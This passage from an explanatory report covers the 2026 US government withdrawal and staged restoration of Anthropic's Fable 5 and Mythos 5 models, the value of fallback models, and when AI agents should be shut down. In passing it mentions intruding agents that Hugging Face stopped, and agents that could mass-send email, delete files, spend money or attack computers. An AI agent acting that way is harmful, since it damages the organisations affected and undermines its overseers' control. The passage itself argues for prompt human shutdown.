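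The models came back in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, about 19 days after the cut-off, though customers of other companies' cloud services waited longer. Anthropic was still discussing access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

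Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". Restarting a system in stages based on tests is sensible. But the two sides had to work out the tests after the stop, so customers could not know whether to wait for Fable 5 or rebuild their systems around another model.

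### When waiting is the greater danger

Many software tasks are much easier to stop than a refinery, where staff cannot reverse the damage if a distillation column explodes. Abruptly stopping an agent that is searching the web or drafting a report wastes some work. If the agent is writing code, the developers usually have earlier versions, and staff can restore a database from a backup.

Delay can do far more harm, because an agent may be able to send thousands of emails or delete a company's files while people agree on an orderly shutdown. Hugging Face was right to stop the intruding agents before it knew whose they were, even though this could have left somebody's work unfinished. For an agent that is spending money or attacking other computers, the best default is to revoke its credentials immediately and repair the damage afterwards.

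The exceptions are jobs that keep something safe, such as defending a network, and jobs that are dangerous to leave half done. For example, an agent might be stopped after removing a patient's old prescription but before entering the new one. Developers can usually identify these jobs in advance and give them a fallback or a safer order of steps.

### How much the June case depended on older models

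The withdrawal was unusually easy for customers to cope with. Nobody outside Anthropic's testing programmes could have relied on Fable 5 for more than three days, and many companies presumably still had the settings and instructions they had used with Opus 4.8. The older model had also handled much of the demand until that week, so Anthropic probably still had enough computing power to run it for everyone.

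Losing every Anthropic model at once would have been harder. The US Department of War is a rough comparison. It began removing Anthropic's models in March after a dispute with the company, and three months later it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to alternatives (Fortune, 2026). Up to a third may still have depended on Anthropic's models, even though the department had planned the change and had strong reasons to finish it.

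The same order would also have done more damage if it had come a year later. By then, customers might have built agents for jobs that only Fable 5 could do, and Anthropic might have retired Opus 4.8. A duty to keep reserve models running would help with the retirement of Opus 4.8, but not with the jobs that only Fable 5 could do.

The government's order did not cover the older models, so they remained available even though they could do what had caused the alarm. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. All eight of the other models it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. A ban on every model with that ability would have removed the fallbacks too.

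An administration official told Axios of a different test, based on whether a model's overall capability reached the level of Mythos. Under that test, the older models stayed available in June 2026. As models improve, companies' fallback models will reach that level too, and an order based on it could then withdraw the main model and its fallback on the same night.
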